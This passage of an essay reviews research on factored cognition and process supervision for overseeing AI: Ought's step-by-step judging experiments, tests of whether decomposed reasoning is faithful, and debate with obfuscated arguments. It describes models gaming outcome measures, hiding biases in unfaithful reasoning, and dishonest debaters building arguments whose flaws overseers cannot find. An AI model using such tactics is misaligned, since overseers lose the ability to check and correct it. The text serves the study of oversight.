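Oversight has a similar limit. Suppose a model reads the whole rail report and names water in the tunnel as the largest budget risk, citing pages 40 and 260. The councillor can check those two pages in a few minutes, but would have to read the whole report to find out whether the model overlooked something worse on page 180. With a pipeline, the councillor could compare one worker's note with its thirty pages and ask nine colleagues to check the other notes, a division of labour that a single pass doesn't offer. However,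 the pipeline might have missed the tunnel problem, and every colleague could approve their note without noticing.

### Supervising the process instead of the outcome

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Ought, 2022) turned the oversight motive into a general argument about how to build AI systems. Developers can supervise outcomes, by adjusting a system according to how well its results score, or process, by judging whether each part of the work is the right thing to do without waiting for the result. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

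Ought gives two reasons to supervise process rather than outcomes. First, some important tasks, such as forecasting a policy's effects decades ahead, don't produce outcomes soon enough to learn from. Second, a capable system trained on an outcome measure may learn to game it, in the worst case by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. Supervising process reduces this second risk but probably doesn't remove it, because a wrong step can also look right. In OpenAI's experiment with book summaries, a labeler could approve a summary that faithfully repeated an error from the lower-level summaries.

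The plan depends on factored cognition because someone has to break each long task into short ones that make sense by themselves. Ought's example is finding out whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The person clarifies the question, searches for studies, and asks whether each one had similar participants, was a randomized trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and has an acceptable risk of bias. They discard the studies that fail and summarize the rest. Another person could check any of these steps.

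Dividing a system into parts doesn't by itself make it easy to check. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi, has three networks with distinct jobs, one of which appears to model how the game will develop. But training adjusts all three together so that the program wins more, and none of them has to correspond to anything a person could interpret. The same could happen to a pipeline if developers trained its workers and aggregator jointly on final answers. The workers' notes might turn into whatever helps the aggregator most, even if people could no longer understand them.

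Ought concedes that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems had already replaced more structured ones. Ought hoped that process-based systems would become good enough for people to choose them for high-stakes work if early advanced AI caused trouble. The equal-compute results against multi-agent systems therefore don't refute this argument, but they are relevant to how much accuracy people would lose by following it. The larger the loss, the harder it will be to persuade anyone to accept it.

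### Movie reviews judged one step at a time

Process supervision works only if people who see one step at a time can tell good work from bad. Ought tested narrow contexts on human participants before it built language-model pipelines.

In Relay Programming, one of the experiments on Ought's project page, programmers passed mathematical puzzles along a chain. Each had ten minutes to read the notes and code so far and add to them. In 2018, 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. They had little practice and many chains were short, so a trained group might have done much better. In the longest chain, which had 41 players, a mistake in one line of code remained until the end because it was so hard to find in ten minutes.

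Ought then moved from producing work in pieces to judging it in pieces. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert argued for the claim whether it was true or false, using subclaims backed by short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

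Judges who hadn't read the review each saw a single step. One judge might see a subclaim with its quotations and estimate how likely it was to be true. Another might see the main claim with its subclaims, which they had to assume were true. At least four people judged each step, and the claim passed only if every step did.

The table shows how well this worked on about 50 claims, roughly half of them true. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that judges accepted.

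| What the argument contained | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Claim only | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Judges who saw only the claim were guessing, and the perfect precision in that row comes from two accepted claims. Arguments helped, but even with subclaims the judges rejected 14 of 24 true claims. These figures are also a best case, because Ought chose the settings for each row after seeing the data. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, so the result depended heavily on how Ought combined their estimates. With another setting, accuracy for the arguments with subclaims was 55%, while rejecting every claim would have scored 51%.

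Narrow context caused some of the errors. One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. The review gave several hints about their age, including that one was a college graduate, but the second expert had only 200 characters for a rebuttal and couldn't fit in enough of them.

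The experiment tested at most two layers of argument, and two layers weren't clearly better than one, even though some judges of the two-layer arguments saw more text. Ought's employees wrote the claims and chose ones that suited a two-layer argument. No group of judges read the whole review, which was only about a page long, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy judges lost by seeing only part of it. Ought hoped to reach five layers and to judge claims about entire collections of books. Its project page lists no later experiment with human judges, and the later dated entries are a library and a tutorial for writing programs that call language models.

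### Separate contexts and faithful reasoning

A model's written reasoning is useful for oversight only if it is faithful, that is, if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen et al., 2023) cites two studies that found unfaithful reasoning. In one, models gave answers biased against demographic groups and justified them without mentioning the bias. In the other, models often gave the same answer even after researchers cut their reasoning short or added mistakes to it.

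Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared three ways of prompting a model to reason:

- Ordinary chain of thought, in one context.
- Chain-of-thought decomposition: the model writes subquestions and answers them, all in one context.
- Factored decomposition: the model writes subquestions, separate calls answer them without seeing the original question, and a final call answers the question from the results.

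One test question is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In factored decomposition, one model call finds that The Shins formed in 1996 and another finds that Paramore formed in 2004. Neither call's prompt mentions the comparison. When later subquestions depend on earlier answers, the model inserts those answers before sending out the next batch.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each step to see how soon the model settled on its final answer. They also inserted a mistake into one step, had the model rewrite the steps after it, and checked whether the answer changed. If neither change affects the answer much, the model probably isn't relying on what it wrote. In two other tests, they tried to bias the model, either by having the user suggest a wrong answer or by making "A" the correct choice in every worked example. The model never mentioned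 these influences in the reasoning they inspected, so a drop in accuracy suggests that something other than the written reasoning affected the answer.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
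| Change in accuracy, user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Change in accuracy, every example's answer is "A" | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

Using separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with chain of thought. The same model scored 79.7% when it had worked examples but wrote no reasoning, so factored decomposition kept about a third of the benefit of reasoning. A drop of this size on 1,200 questions is unlikely to be due to chance.

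Writing subquestions had a different effect from answering them in separate contexts. In the tests with inserted mistakes, most of the change came from writing subquestions, even when they were answered in a single context. When users suggested a wrong answer, using subquestions in a single context made the model easier to sway than ordinary chain of thought did, and only separate contexts helped. The suggestion can't influence a subquestion answered in a separate context unless the subquestion repeats it. The calls that write the subquestions and give the final answer still receive the original question with the suggestion in it, which may be why some of the effect remained.

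These tests measure whether the answer depends on the written steps, which is only part of faithfulness. A model could rely on its steps and still leave out other reasons for its answer. The mistake test may also underrate chain of thought, because a model that notices an inserted error and corrects it in the next sentence will keep its answer for a good reason. And if answers depend more on the written steps, an undetected mistake in them does more damage, so greater dependence is acceptable only if somebody checks the steps.

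Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested only this one model, on four sets of short multiple-choice questions. Their percentages are therefore dated, and training models to reason at length could have changed the comparison in either direction. But the questions were so short that the size of the context window can't explain the results. Any effect of separate contexts came from hiding information from each call, which developers can still do with a million-token model.

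Several newer results give reasons for caution about written reasoning. Qwen3-30B lost only a few points of accuracy when Tran and Kiela deleted most of its reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.5 often abandoned its stated plan in Jha and colleagues' traces. Gemini 2.5 Flash's visible reasoning was much shorter than its reported token count implied, so an overseer may not see all of it. These results suggest that the problem still exists. They don't suggest that decomposition would reduce it, because none of the experiments compared reasoning in one context with reasoning split across separate contexts.

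### Judgments that no single step contains

Some judgments depend on an overall impression. One review in Ought's experiment describes a film in which a woman named Ruth deals with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a driver whose truck spews smoke in a traffic jam, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. Ought notes that the paragraph is positive about the film as a whole, although no single sentence conveys this. A judge who sees two quotations from the paragraph has almost no evidence of that overall impression. Under one of Ought's settings, judges rejected twelve true claims, and ambiguous or indirect evidence of this kind contributed to six of those rejections. The masked-character task poses a similar difficulty for models.

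Ought expected larger trees to help by leaving room to discuss such nuances, but it didn't test this. Longer windows allow a simpler approach, in which one call reads the whole review instead of two quotations and describes its tone. A person could then check the description against a single page. This works less well for a novel, because checking an impression of the whole book requires reading it.

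A different problem arises when every step looks right but the steps together don't support the conclusion. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasized the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. These seem to support the claim, but the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. Judges missed the gap, and the second expert could answer only with quotations, none of which made it clear.

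*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a deliberate version of this problem in debate, an oversight method in which two debaters defend opposite answers before a human judge. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument, because in each round the debaters split one disputed claim into smaller ones, until they reach a claim the judge can assess. A dishonest debater could make a series of true claims with a misleading overall implication, leaving the honest debater with no false claim to dispute.

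Their remedy was to ask in every round which answer the claims support, so that the honest debater can dispute the inference itself. A pipeline could similarly use a separate call to check whether the workers' notes support the final answer. This check might have caught the error about the banned film, but it wouldn't catch the tunnel problem, because the notes don't contain the facts it would need.

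### Flaws that no checker can find cheaply

In Barnes and Christiano's experiments, human debaters argued about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often construct an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can say where the argument fails. Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for such arguments.

The debater chooses a reasonable-sounding subclaim that would help support the wrong answer and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. They then defend that subclaim in the same way, and so on. If the answer is wrong and the chances are independent, ten such subclaims have less than a 0.1% chance of all being true. The debater can therefore be almost certain that the argument contains a false claim without knowing which one, so the opponent can't expose it by asking the right question.

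Their simplified example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in cryptography. The honest debater shows that the number isn't prime, using a standard test that doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without doing much of the work of factoring the number. The dishonest debater can also reply that the honest proof must contain a mistake. The judge then has two complicated arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains an error. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would succeed, because a judge could learn that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. They saw no such clue in the physics arguments.

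Checking steps at random helps only if the argument is short or has many flaws. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, checking 20 random steps finds it 2% of the time. If 100 steps are wrong, 20 checks find at least one about 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search, or robust enough that it could fail only through many errors. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

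Writing out the whole argument for people to check may be impossible too. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation that is short in a form an AI can judge can be far too long in a form humans can judge. If the length of the human version grew with the square of the AI version, for example, a million steps would become a trillion. Natural ways of breaking such a computation into smaller problems run into obfuscated arguments. Researchers have since proposed debate rules intended to avoid these arguments, but disagree about how much the rules would help in practice.

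This is a serious objection to the hope that step-by-step checking could work at any scale. It matters much less for a pipeline of eleven calls, where people can check every call and nobody is trying to hide a flaw. It also doesn't favor end-to-end reasoning, because one wrong step in 100,000 tokens of a single model's reasoning would be just as hard to find.

### When the model chooses the steps

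The human-designed pipelines of 2022 are impractical for tasks that nobody has broken down in advance. Ought therefore suggested that a system could break down a task as it goes, since people can supervise the decomposition too. But if the supervised model chooses the steps, it also chooses what the overseer sees. In the rail report, the steps might leave out what the tunnel budget assumes about the ground, even if every answer is correct.

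Ought replied that every proposed action should come with reasons, and that a separate part of the system should evaluate them. The evaluator would reject a change that improved the overall score but left some component without a clear role. Ought admitted that this assumes a fairly sharp distinction between components that have a clear role and those that don't. It also considered such systems less stable than systems trained on outcomes. The evaluator would presumably need enough knowledge of the whole task to detect a missing question, so it couldn't work entirely in a narrow context.

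Recursive language models write their decomposition of a task as code, so a person can see which passages each call received and what it returned. But the final answer may not come from those visible steps. Qwen3-Coder, for example, didn't use its own stored list of pairs. Current models also don't reliably choose good steps. GPT-5.2 needed hints before recursion helped it with mathematics and computer science, and in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' experiment, the model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without the original context, then repeated them.

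### Scaffolding, tool or price of oversight

Some researchers and developers think better models make decomposition unnecessary, though they usually argue this about particular tasks rather than about factored cognition. Tran and Kiela take roughly this position on multi-hop questions. Kim, Gu and colleagues expect teams of agents to add less as single agents improve. Yan recommended a single agent for coding in 2025, then allowed for reviewers and advisers in 2026. Anthropic now tells developers how to merge subagents back into the main agent. The evidence for this view concerns accuracy, cost and speed, and none of these studies tested whether people could check a single agent's work as easily as a pipeline's.

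Zhang, Kraska and Khattab treat decomposition as a tool the model should choose for itself while it works. Anthropic's workflows in Claude Code follow the same idea. Larger windows needn't make this tool obsolete, since a model can read a short input directly and split a long one. Yang and colleagues' theorem gives another reason to keep it, because recursion lets a model carry out longer computations in a context of a given size. Under this view, any benefit for oversight is incidental, because the model chooses splits for expected performance, whether or not a person could check them.

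Ought considered decomposition worth some loss of accuracy if it lets people supervise the process. Radhakrishnan and colleagues estimated the loss at 4.2 points for the model and questions they tested, and they hoped further training would reduce it. Christiano, who helped start this line of work, became less confident that checking steps would be enough. By 2020 he and Barnes thought overseers would need either a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or some way to trust what models learn from data without verifying each case.

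Developers can also combine a single pass with separate checks like factored verification, Cognition's reviewer and the refutation step in Claude Code's research feature. These checks would give the councillor some protection against false claims in the answer, but wouldn't show how the model reached that answer or what it passed over.
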